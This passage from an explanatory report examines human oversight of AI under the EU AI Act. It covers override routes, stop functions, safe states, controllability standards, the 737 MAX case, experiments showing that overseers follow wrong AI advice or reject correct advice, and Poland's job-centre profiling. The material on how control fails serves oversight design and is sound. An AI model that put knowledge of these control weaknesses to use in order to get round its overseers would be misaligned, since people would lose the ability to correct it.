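Point (e) covers intervening in a system's operation as well as stopping it. For example, a nurse intervenes by lowering a pump's hourly limit while it keeps running. Point (e) also doesn't require a physical stop button. For the aid system, a menu command could count as a similar procedure, as could a call to an administrator if someone is available to answer.

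### Following one override to the bank account

Take a self-employed applicant who is entitled to €520 a month. The aid system proposes €180, because it has counted a one-off payment as regular income. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes how such a case should begin. When income records conflict with what the applicant declared, a welfare system should alert a person and, if necessary, hand over control. From there, the correction can fail at seven points:

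1. The system detects the conflict and alerts a caseworker. This fails if nobody programmed a check for one-off payments, or if the alert goes to someone on leave.
2. The software holds the payment. This fails if the alert is only a message and the overnight payment run sends €180 anyway.
3. The caseworker examines the evidence. This fails if the screen shows total income but not the bank statement behind it.
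4. The caseworker enters €520. This fails if the form accepts only amounts close to the proposal, or if a manager has to approve every change and doesn't.
5. The payment software picks up the new amount. This fails if it still reads the field that contains the system's proposal.
6. The family receives €520 and a letter explaining the award. This fails if the letter still quotes €180, because the family may then fear that it will have to repay the difference.
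7. The correction lasts. This fails if the system recalculates every award the following month and restores the old amount.

If each step works 97% of the time and the failures are independent, all seven steps succeed in about 81% of cases (0.97⁷). Nearly one override in five would fail at some step, even though an audit of any single step would find that it almost always works. The department should therefore test the whole route by following test applications from the first alert to the payment order and then through the next monthly recalculation.

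The fifth step needs particular care because the software must cancel the €180 payment and order the €520 one together. If it cancels the old payment and then crashes, the family gets nothing that month. If it orders the new one without cancelling the old, the family gets €700 and later a demand to repay €180. Engineers call a paired change "atomic" if either both parts happen or neither does.

The log should record the amount paid as well as the proposal and the caseworker's decision. An entry that reads "caseworker set €520" doesn't prove that the department paid €520.

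The EDPS warns that the tools for intervening may be unclear or slow to respond, and that many systems are set up to favour automation over manual input. For example, an office system can let caseworkers accept a proposal with one click but require a written justification to change it, which gives a busy caseworker a reason to accept. The department could ask for a short reason in both cases. At 20 seconds per file and 200 files a day, this would take the whole office a little over an hour a day, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend on removing the difference.

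### What a reversal cannot bring back

If the department discovers the mistake only after paying €180 for three months, it owes the family €1,020. It can calculate and pay that sum if it has kept the original application, the system's proposal and the aid rules that applied at the time. But if the family was evicted in May, paying the arrears in June won't reverse the eviction. And if the department told the housing office that the family had little need, somebody has to correct that record as well.

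Reversing a mistake that favoured an applicant can itself cause harm. A family overpaid by €300 a month for five months would suddenly owe €1,500, which it has probably spent. Software that decides how much to reclaim is therefore likely to need human oversight too.

The EDPS gives a starker example, a system that picks out people for arrest and search. An officer who reviews the case may release someone the system wrongly identified, but that person has already been arrested. Review by sampling has the same problem. An insulin dose can't be reversed in the strict sense, because nobody can remove it from the body and sugar only counteracts it.

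AESIA proposes that a person validate each dose or aid amount before it takes effect. Where that is impractical, a provider can use delays, staged execution and caps to limit irreversible harm.

Delaying a decision before it takes effect gives staff time to override it, so they don't have to reverse it later. If an agency holds refusals for two working days before sending them, a caseworker who spots a mistake on the first day only has to change the file. The agency can send approvals at once, because a wrong approval rarely does urgent harm. But applicants for emergency aid can't wait two days for any answer, so a caseworker needs to look at their files straight away.

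Staged execution divides an action into smaller steps, with a check between them. An insulin pump that calculates a correction of six units might give two, wait for the next blood readings and then continue. If the readings reveal a sensor fault after the first step, the patient has received two unnecessary units instead of six. When blood sugar really is high, staging lowers it more slowly, so the manufacturer would need clinical evidence for the size and timing of the steps.

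A cap limits how much can go wrong before anyone intervenes. The worst case is roughly the permitted rate multiplied by the time people need to notice and stop a fault, which the provider should have estimated during design. If the aid system is allowed to cut 40 existing awards a day and the department takes three days to notice and stop a fault, up to 120 families lose money. With a cap of ten a day, up to 30 do. A wrongful cut can leave a family without food, while a justified cut delayed by the cap only costs the department money.

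### What makes a system controllable

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international technical specification known as TS 8200, covers the technical means behind all these powers. It calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. Under the specification, a controllable system must be able to show its state to a controller, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions, changing its state as a result.

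The aid system would meet the first condition if it showed whether each file was proposed, on hold, decided or paid, and the second if a "hold" command stopped the payment. A phone app that still displays "dosing paused" after losing its connection to the pump fails the first condition, and the patient may go back to sleep believing the pump has stopped.

In TS 8200, a state is safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including an uncertain one. For example, if nobody knows whether a pump has stopped, people should treat its state as unsafe until they have checked.

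Taken literally, this definition is too strict for an insulin pump, because a patient who depends on it faces unwanted consequences whether a faulty pump runs or stops. A workable safe state is one in which the stopped system causes no *unacceptable* harm, usually for a limited time. The specification also separates safety from stability, which only means that a system's parameters stay roughly the same. For example, a switched-off pump is stable but may be very unsafe after some hours.

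TS 8200 describes an "out of control state", in which a system can no longer receive or carry out workable instructions. The causes include broken communication, exhausted resources and security problems. A stop command that runs through the same software as the fault may therefore fail when someone needs it. The specification treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one providing the AI and the other providing the control. This is a good reason to give the pump a physical switch that works without the app.

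Taking over is separate from deciding what to do next. A nurse who takes over the pump still has to choose a dose. ISO/IEC defines a transfer of control as a handover of "control points", the parts of the interface where someone can apply a control. EDPS cites research by Methnani and colleagues, who warn that designers who assume people can take over immediately in high-risk situations risk severe miscoordination. TS 8200 allows the handover to include a confirmation. The pump could continue at a dose rate the doctor has already approved until the nurse confirms that they have taken over, so that there is no gap in control.

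The specification allows the controller to be a person or "another external agent", such as a second computer program. A provider could therefore meet both conditions with no human involved, which would not satisfy Article 14.

A newer ISO/IEC draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105, extends TS 8200 with guidance on human control and monitoring throughout a system's life cycle. It also covers oversight during design and training, whereas Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. A twelve-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025. Neither document is a European harmonised standard, so a provider that follows them gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. TS 8200 is still useful to engineers, mainly for its emphasis on defining each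 state and how the system enters it.

### Lessons from emergency stops

Builders of industrial machines have dealt with stop functions for much longer. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) sets out how an emergency stop should work. A single human action must trigger it, and it must be available at all times. It must override every other function without impairing protective ones, such as the release of trapped people. The machine must then stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset itself must not restart the machine.

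The standard covers machinery, not medical pumps or office software, but its rule on resetting also works well for them. When a technician repairs the aid system and lifts the stop, the software shouldn't immediately send the queued refusals. The faulty version may have produced them, so a caseworker should check them first. A pause that expired by itself after an hour would break the same rule.

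ISO also requires a design that lets people decide to press the button without first considering what will happen. This is difficult in an office. A caseworker who suspects a discriminatory pattern will hesitate if the stop might also block Friday's payments to 3,000 families. The designers therefore have to decide in advance what the stop covers.

An emergency stop normally covers the whole machine, but ISO allows it to cover a smaller zone where, for example, stopping all linked machinery could create additional hazards. The aid system's stop could halt new recommendations and unsent refusals but let approved payments continue. A mistaken stop would then do little harm, so the department could let any caseworker stop the system but allow only the head of department to restart it.

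Under the standard, an emergency stop complements other safeguards but does not replace them. A pump manufacturer could not justify leaving out a dose limit by providing a stop button, especially since the patient may be asleep when the overdose begins.

Machine builders also distinguish between ways of stopping. A category 0 stop removes power from the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, a trade article on US practice, adds category 2, a controlled stop that leaves power available. The article treats emergency stops as category 1, whereas under the ISO standard the choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment. The ISO approach is sounder because a controlled stop relies on the machine's controls, which may have failed.

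Cutting the power to a machine can be dangerous, because some part of it often has to keep working for the rest to stop safely. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires lifting machinery to be built so that a load can't fall freely and unexpectedly if the power fails or the operator stops working. A lift must not brake so hard that it injures the people inside. If it stops between floors and they could fall out, its doors must stay closed. ISO notes that brakes and magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place by magnetism, may have to keep operating during an emergency stop.

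### Why switching off is not always safe

AESIA wants every high-risk system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for restoring the work the system supports. Immediate deactivation resembles a category 0 stop, but Article 14 requires a halt in a safe state, which may take longer to reach. AESIA's guide does not cover what should happen to a patient once the insulin pump has stopped.

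How to stop an AI-controlled insulin pump safely depends on the fault. If the dosing software is unreliable but the pump works, it may be safest to switch off the AI and continue at a fixed rate set by the doctor. If the pump is delivering too much insulin, all delivery has to stop immediately. Someone must then check the patient's blood sugar and be ready to inject insulin within hours.

With two emergency buttons, a frightened patient would have to diagnose the fault before choosing one. A single button that stops all delivery would probably be better, because a large overdose can kill sooner than a short interruption. The pump could then sound an alarm and show how long the patient can safely go without insulin. Switching to the fixed rate could be an ordinary menu option for less urgent problems.

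A self-driving car in traffic presents a similar choice. At 100 km/h it covers about 28 metres every second. If someone cuts the power in the middle lane, the car may stop among fast-moving vehicles. A controlled stop would steer it to the hard shoulder first, but the cameras and steering must keep working for several more seconds to do this. If the cameras have failed, braking in the lane with the hazard lights on may be the best option. The manufacturer therefore has to define a safe state for each kind of failure.

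The benefits office has no moving machinery to halt, but stopping its software becomes harmful within weeks because applications pile up. Suppose eight caseworkers handle 200 applications a day with the system and only 64 without it. The backlog grows by 136 a day, and after two working weeks 1,360 families are waiting. Once the system is running again, clearing that backlog at 50 extra files a day takes more than five weeks. A head of department who knows this may keep a doubtful system running.

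A continuity plan can make the stop usable again by putting urgent cases first. If 30 of the 200 daily applications are urgent, the caseworkers can decide all of them by hand on the day they arrive and still get through 34 others. They also need access to the files without the AI system and must remember how to calculate an award, which new staff may never have done. The department could work without the system for one day each quarter to keep staff in practice and test whether they can really decide 64 applications a day.

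### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner could in principle override its MCAS software, but could not do so reliably in an emergency. MCAS automatically adjusted the stabiliser, the horizontal tail surface that helps control whether the nose points up or down. According to the EDPS, Boeing assumed that MCAS could handle structured tasks while the pilots dealt with situations that needed judgement.

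MCAS sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. The pilots had too little information about the system and too little training, and they hesitated or struggled to override it. The EDPS counts this among the causes of two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

In its short account, the EDPS blames over-reliance on automation but also describes pilots who had come to distrust MCAS. These problems need different remedies. A warning about automation bias may help people who trust a system too much, but it does little for a pilot who already suspects the software and doesn't know how to take control from it. That pilot needs a clear indication of which function is moving the aircraft, and practice in switching it off.

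MCAS was conventional control software rather than machine learning, but an AI system would present the same difficulty. The power to override in point (d) of Article 14(4) depends on the understanding required by point (a). An overseer who has never heard of a function can't recognise that it is failing, and will lose time looking for the right control.

A patient who wakes at night with falling blood sugar is in a situation more like the pilots' than a caseworker's. A caseworker who is unsure about an award can put the file aside and ask a colleague. Having an engineer press the pump's stop button in a laboratory shows only that the button works, so the manufacturer should test the stop function on people who have just woken up and don't know which fault to expect, and count how many reach a safe state in time.

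## How well do human overseers perform when tested?

A stop button or an override field helps only if overseers use it in the right cases. In experiments, people often accept an AI system's mistakes and also reject some of its correct outputs. Whether oversight reduces total errors depends on how often people do each and how often the system is wrong.

### Ability and threshold

Signal detection theory describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory separates an overseer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from their threshold for intervening, which is how suspicious an output has to look before they change it. The two are easy to confuse. For example, a caseworker who overturned recommendations by coin toss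 would catch about half of the errors without any ability to recognise them.

To separate them, a test has to record two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas:

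- Ability: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- Threshold: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The coin-tosser's rates are both 50%, which gives a d′ of 0. A caseworker who corrects 84% of errors and changes 16% of correct outputs has a d′ of about 2. A higher c means the overseer is more reluctant to intervene.

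These formulas can give an infinite estimate of ability when a test is small. This happens, for example, if a caseworker catches all five planted errors, a hit rate of 100%. The usual correction adds a half to the number caught and one to the number planted, which changes the hit rate to 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

### How review can double the number of errors

In an example with invented figures, a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 2% are wrong. An overseer reviews them all, catches 40% of the errors and overturns 3% of the correct decisions.

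| | Wrong decisions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 200 | 9,800 |
| Overseer overturns | 80 | 294 |
| Overseer leaves alone | 120 | 9,506 |

If every overturned error is corrected and every overturned correct decision becomes wrong, the overseer fixes 80 of the 200 errors, leaving 120, and adds 294 new ones, which raises the total to 414. A manager who counts only the 80 corrections would think the review was working well.

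The overseer's false-alarm rate looks low, but it applies to 49 times as many decisions as the hit rate does. Changing one assumption at a time shows what would reverse the result:

| Change | Errors corrected | Errors added | Total before review | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 294 | 200 | 414 |
| Overseer catches every error | 200 | 294 | 200 | 294 |
| Overseer overturns only 0.5% of correct decisions | 80 | 49 | 200 | 169 |
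| System is wrong in 10% of cases | 400 | 270 | 1,000 | 870 |
| Overseer sees only 1,000 flagged cases, 100 of them wrong | 40 | 27 | 200 | 187 |
| A colleague has to agree to each change | 72 | 44 | 200 | 172 |

The last row assumes the colleague approves 90% of good changes and 15% of bad ones. Even catching every error wouldn't be enough, because the false alarms outnumber the original errors. With a hit rate of 40%, review reduces errors only if the false-alarm rate is below about 0.8%, or if the system is wrong in more than about 7% of cases.

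Telling the overseer to be more cautious would achieve little. The overseer in the example has a d′ of about 1.6. Under the standard model, someone with that ability does best by intervening only when almost certain, which corrects about 11 errors and adds about 7. The total number of errors falls from 200 to roughly 195. With a d′ of 3, the best threshold would reduce the total to about 109. Large improvements therefore require overseers to get better at recognising errors, for example through better evidence on the screen or more time per case.

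The total also gives every error the same weight. The overseer adds about 3.7 errors for each one corrected, so the review still does more good than harm if a corrected error is more than 3.7 times as bad as an added one.

### Experienced readers follow wrong suggestions

Much of the best evidence on hit rates comes from mammography, where researchers can find out later who had cancer. In a study published in July 2026, ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the tool missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue as suspicious in another 14.

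When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers that readers find, which is a hit rate, not d′. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images than when the readers worked unaided. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the readers had a median of 14 years' experience.

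The tool's false alarms did less damage. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the tool had marked, up from 21% without it. Its low scores may have reassured them. In one healthy case, the tool scored three areas 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two.

If caseworkers behave the same way, an aid system that flags doubtful applications could make them less careful with the unflagged ones. But the exact figures are uncertain, because this was a pilot study with ten readers, who always worked unaided first.

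Earlier evidence points in the same direction. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks.

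| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Estimated overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is a rough calculation that weights the two rates by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions in the main set. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced radiologists beat that, but only slightly, because all three groups also rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions.

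A reader who chooses the wrong BI-RADS category may be only one step off, so the error doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so the drop doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided.

A 2025 study of a real tool, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had more reassuring results. In it, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Hall (2025) reports that their AUC, a measure of how well they separate cancer from healthy tissue across all possible thresholds, was 4% higher with the tool, and that they looked longer at the areas that contained cancer. Their sensitivity, specificity (the share of healthy cases they clear) and reading time did not differ significantly. The July 2026 study deliberately included many of the tool's mistakes,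 so the two results are compatible. A tool can help readers on average and still make them worse in the cases it gets wrong, which are the ones oversight is supposed to catch.

### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

An early test gave little support to the idea that explanations should let an overseer see when a system's reasoning has gone wrong. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with it. A third of the advice was deliberately wrong. Five experts had scored each drug from 0 (worst choice) to 1 (best).

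Without advice, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average. Correct advice raised the average to 0.384, but this gain was not statistically significant. Wrong advice lowered it to 0.299, a statistically significant drop. The clinicians' confidence in their choices hardly changed, which suggests they did not notice that they had been misled.

The researchers also varied the explanation that came with the wrong advice:

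- With no explanation, the score was 0.298.
- With a placebo, a sentence saying only that the advice was based on patients' diagnostic codes, it was 0.311.
- With a list of the features of the patient's history behind the advice, it was 0.262.
- With rules of thumb for prescribing, it was 0.327.

The feature list produced the lowest score, and the only one significantly below the score without advice. The four scores did not differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't quite establish that the feature list made bad advice more persuasive. It does show that none of the explanations reliably protected clinicians from wrong advice.

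The clinicians also ignored much good advice. Anyone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667, whereas the clinicians scored 0.356 with advice. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning followed the advice in only 5% of cases, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it, and greater familiarity was associated with lower accuracy. Technical knowledge of AI may therefore make people more sceptical of its advice without helping them judge when to reject it.

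A 2026 experiment, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, had a more encouraging result. Six radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI advice, and then with heatmaps that showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the advice came before the radiologists' own reading, they followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

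A heatmap may work better than a list of reasons because the radiologist can check it against the image. If it highlights an area that looks normal, the mistake is visible. In the aid system, a comparable explanation would point to the bank statement behind an income figure, so the caseworker could open it. This account of why heatmaps help is a guess, though, and practice may explain part of the improvement if every reader did the heatmap session last.

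The Milan study also found that forming their own view first barely helped people resist bad advice. When radiologists saw the AI's rating after their initial reading, without heatmaps, they changed a correct rating to match the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases. This suggests that having caseworkers record a provisional view would do little to stop them from giving way to bad advice, though it would still show how often they change their minds.

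*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. The EDPS recommends confidence scores to counter automation bias. These scores may still help in a particular system, but a provider should test that before relying on them.

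### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The largest experiment on whether overseers stop discrimination comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The centre summarised the study on its EU Policy Lab site in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025).

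The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and then received money that they could keep or share with a lender. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" version ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" version used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

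Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair version and a third with the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had actually done.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, an excessive reluctance to use a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

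The professionals rejected the generic AI's advice almost half the time, but it still changed who they chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI this difference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. A small influence in the same direction on every decision was enough to pass on the system's bias. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that a department's caseworkers are correcting discrimination.

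The researchers had warned all the professionals who used the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Since nobody used it without this warning, the experiment can't show whether the warning had any effect, but it was clearly not enough. This is a reason to doubt that the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 requires will prevent the bias.

German and Italian overseers also tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and this preference influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. Removing the AI would therefore not have made the decisions neutral. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

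The tasks were artificial, since adding up numbers is not much like a real job, and the professionals could not phone an applicant or ask for another document. The experiment is still closer to the aid system than the medical studies are, because office staff chose between people using a few personal details and a score.

### Is a person with AI better than the AI alone?

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024, used experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in the aid system.

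Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by 0.23. They did better than either alone, by 0.46, when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI outperformed people.

One study in the analysis shows both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
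|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when the AI is wrong. In signal detection terms, they have a higher d′. People who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one, for example, have little basis for overriding the AI.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked the answers of a model they knew to be right most of the time. They also reanalysed earlier, more optimistic experiments and found that the checkers had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models become more capable, which is discouraging for human oversight. In the aid system, caseworkers will keep this advantage longest where they learn things the software can't, such as a recent job loss.

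The law may have reason to require human oversight even where AI is more accurate. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight: people take over when the system fails, people catch its errors, or people and system together outperform either alone. The meta-analysis tests the third. Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks, so a review that prevents a few serious harms but adds a larger number of minor mistakes could serve its purpose and still lower the accuracy score. But a deployer who relies on this argument should be able to show which errors the reviewers prevent and which they add.

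The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their combined result was positive, but too uncertain to rule out chance.

### The Swedish screening trial

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested such a division of labour in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. They compared AI-supported screening with the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI support did not increase the rate of false alarms.

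The AI sorted the mammograms by risk, sending those with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those with high risk to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader, so radiologists could reserve second readings for the cases where they were most likely to matter.

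The benefit to patients is probably smaller than the rise in sensitivity suggests. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the "interval" cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives interval rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000. That works out at roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer between screenings, and the drop in interval cancers could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might have grown too slowly ever to cause symptoms.

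The trial is strong evidence for combining radiologists with AI, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human oversight because it compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. Measuring what the overseers contributed would require a group in which the same AI decided alone, which would be hard to justify ethically in a cancer screening trial.

Another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to that comparison. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists. The radiologist seems to have added a little to what the AI found. But the radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results, so they gave a second opinion rather than overseeing its output. The review advises against averaging the screening trials because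 each addressed a different question.

### Bainbridge and the loss of practice

Experiments that last a few hours can't show what happens to people who oversee a reliable system for years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing about automated industrial plants, argued that automation undermines the skills people need when it fails. Designers automate the routine work and leave operators to monitor the process and take over in an emergency, but operators who only monitor gradually lose their skills through lack of practice. They also lose track of what the process is doing because they no longer control it.

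A failure that the automation can't handle is likely to be unusual, so the operator needs more skill to deal with it than routine work requires. Monitoring is also hard, since even motivated people can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. Operators get less practice as automation improves and failures become rarer, so operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training.

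If an aid system were wrong in 2% of cases, a caseworker who handles 25 files a day would see an error about every second day. If the software company cut the error rate to 0.1%, the caseworker would see one about every 40 working days. Families would be better off overall, but the caseworker would have far less practice at recognising mistakes and good reason to expect none. This problem is smaller for caseworkers who still work through each file themselves than for those who only approve the result, and it is very large for a nurse who hasn't calculated an insulin dose by hand since the hospital introduced the pump.

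Later research on automation supports parts of this account. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1995 on how poorly people perform once automation has taken them "out of the loop" and they have lost awareness of the situation. Faas and colleagues add that long periods of monitoring can be monotonous and take experts away from their core expertise, which may weaken their motivation and skill.

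None of the experiments described above measured whether people lose skill over time. The radiologists tested had mostly learned to read mammograms without AI. If Bainbridge is right, their successors may do worse, because they will have had less unaided practice. Dratsch and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern, since inexperienced readers were swayed most by wrong suggestions. But the experiment compared different people at one moment rather than following the same people over time.

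### From the laboratory to daily work

The AI in the laboratory studies was wrong far more often than a usable product would be, because researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them. A third of the advice in Jacobs and colleagues' study was wrong, as were 30% of the suggestions in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and almost half of those in the July 2026 study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, therefore warns against applying Dratsch and colleagues' figures directly to practice, and the Milan researchers say their own study shows the direction of the effect, not how often it occurs.

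Overseers could perform better or worse at work than in experiments. At work they can consult a colleague, request another document and learn a system's weak points over months, which experiments usually don't allow. They also have more at stake than the clinicians in the study by Jacobs and colleagues, who each received a $20 gift card. But they are also tired, have a queue of cases, and have seen the system be right hundreds of times in a row. Rare errors are probably harder to notice than frequent ones, so overseers could well catch a smaller share of errors in a real office than in the laboratory.

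The general patterns are more likely to carry over to other settings than the percentages. In both the 2023 and the Milan experiments, experience reduced the influence of wrong advice but did not remove it. People also rejected correct advice in medicine, hiring and lending. None of these studies tested benefits caseworkers, so the size of these effects among them is unknown.

Measuring the hit rate in a working office would be laborious. A department handling 200 applications a day with an error rate of 2% would produce 40 errors in ten working days, enough for a rough estimate. To find those 40, however, someone would have to decide all 2,000 files again independently, which would take 100 hours at three minutes a file.

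## Why does oversight on paper fail to give control in practice?

In experiments, overseers miss errors even when they are free to intervene. In real organisations they often are not, for example because they lack time, have a production target to meet, or have a manager who dislikes overrides.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only if four conditions hold:

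- **Causal power.** The overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to see that harm is likely and which action would prevent it.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job too dull for anyone to stay alert.
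- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts these conditions but replaces the third, self-control, with "agency", by which it mostly means the freedom to override without fearing the consequences. The two call for different remedies. A driver who is falling asleep lacks self-control and needs a break, while a caseworker who is afraid of a manager lacks agency and needs protection.

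Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover much of the first three conditions by providing for overseers who can understand, override and stop a system, and who have training, authority and support. Neither mentions the overseer's intentions, which depend heavily on what the employer rewards.

### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. The second group could apply for the widest range of help, while the third had no right to any regular employment programme. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI, but as in the aid system, a caseworker received a recommendation and made the final choice.

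Caseworkers rarely overrode the system's results. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics that put the rate at just under 1 in 100, while *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) gives a rate below 4%.

In some offices, staff had little power to override the system. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Elsewhere, AlgorithmWatch reports, staff mostly lacked time to consider the results in detail and worried about repercussions if someone later questioned a decision. Accepting the software's result was also less work, because caseworkers had to give reasons only when they disagreed with it.

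Caseworkers also lacked information. The software applied a secret scoring formula to eight facts already on file and 16 answers that the caseworker entered. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the labour ministry had adjusted this formula to put 60% of people in the second group and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. The law said help should match each person's needs, but the ministry had done no statistical analysis of those needs. A caseworker could move one client to another group but could not correct a quota, especially without knowing it existed.

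The override rate also understates how often caseworkers disagreed with the system. Some changed the answers they entered so that it would recommend the group they wanted. The records would then show them accepting a recommendation they had in effect chosen. Nobody knows how common this was, but a low override rate can reflect hidden disagreement as well as deference.

Outside institutions eventually challenged the system, which the individual reviews had not done. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in the third group. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the scheme on narrower grounds, because the government rather than parliament had decided which data the scheme could use. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019.

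### Robodebt and the Uber test car

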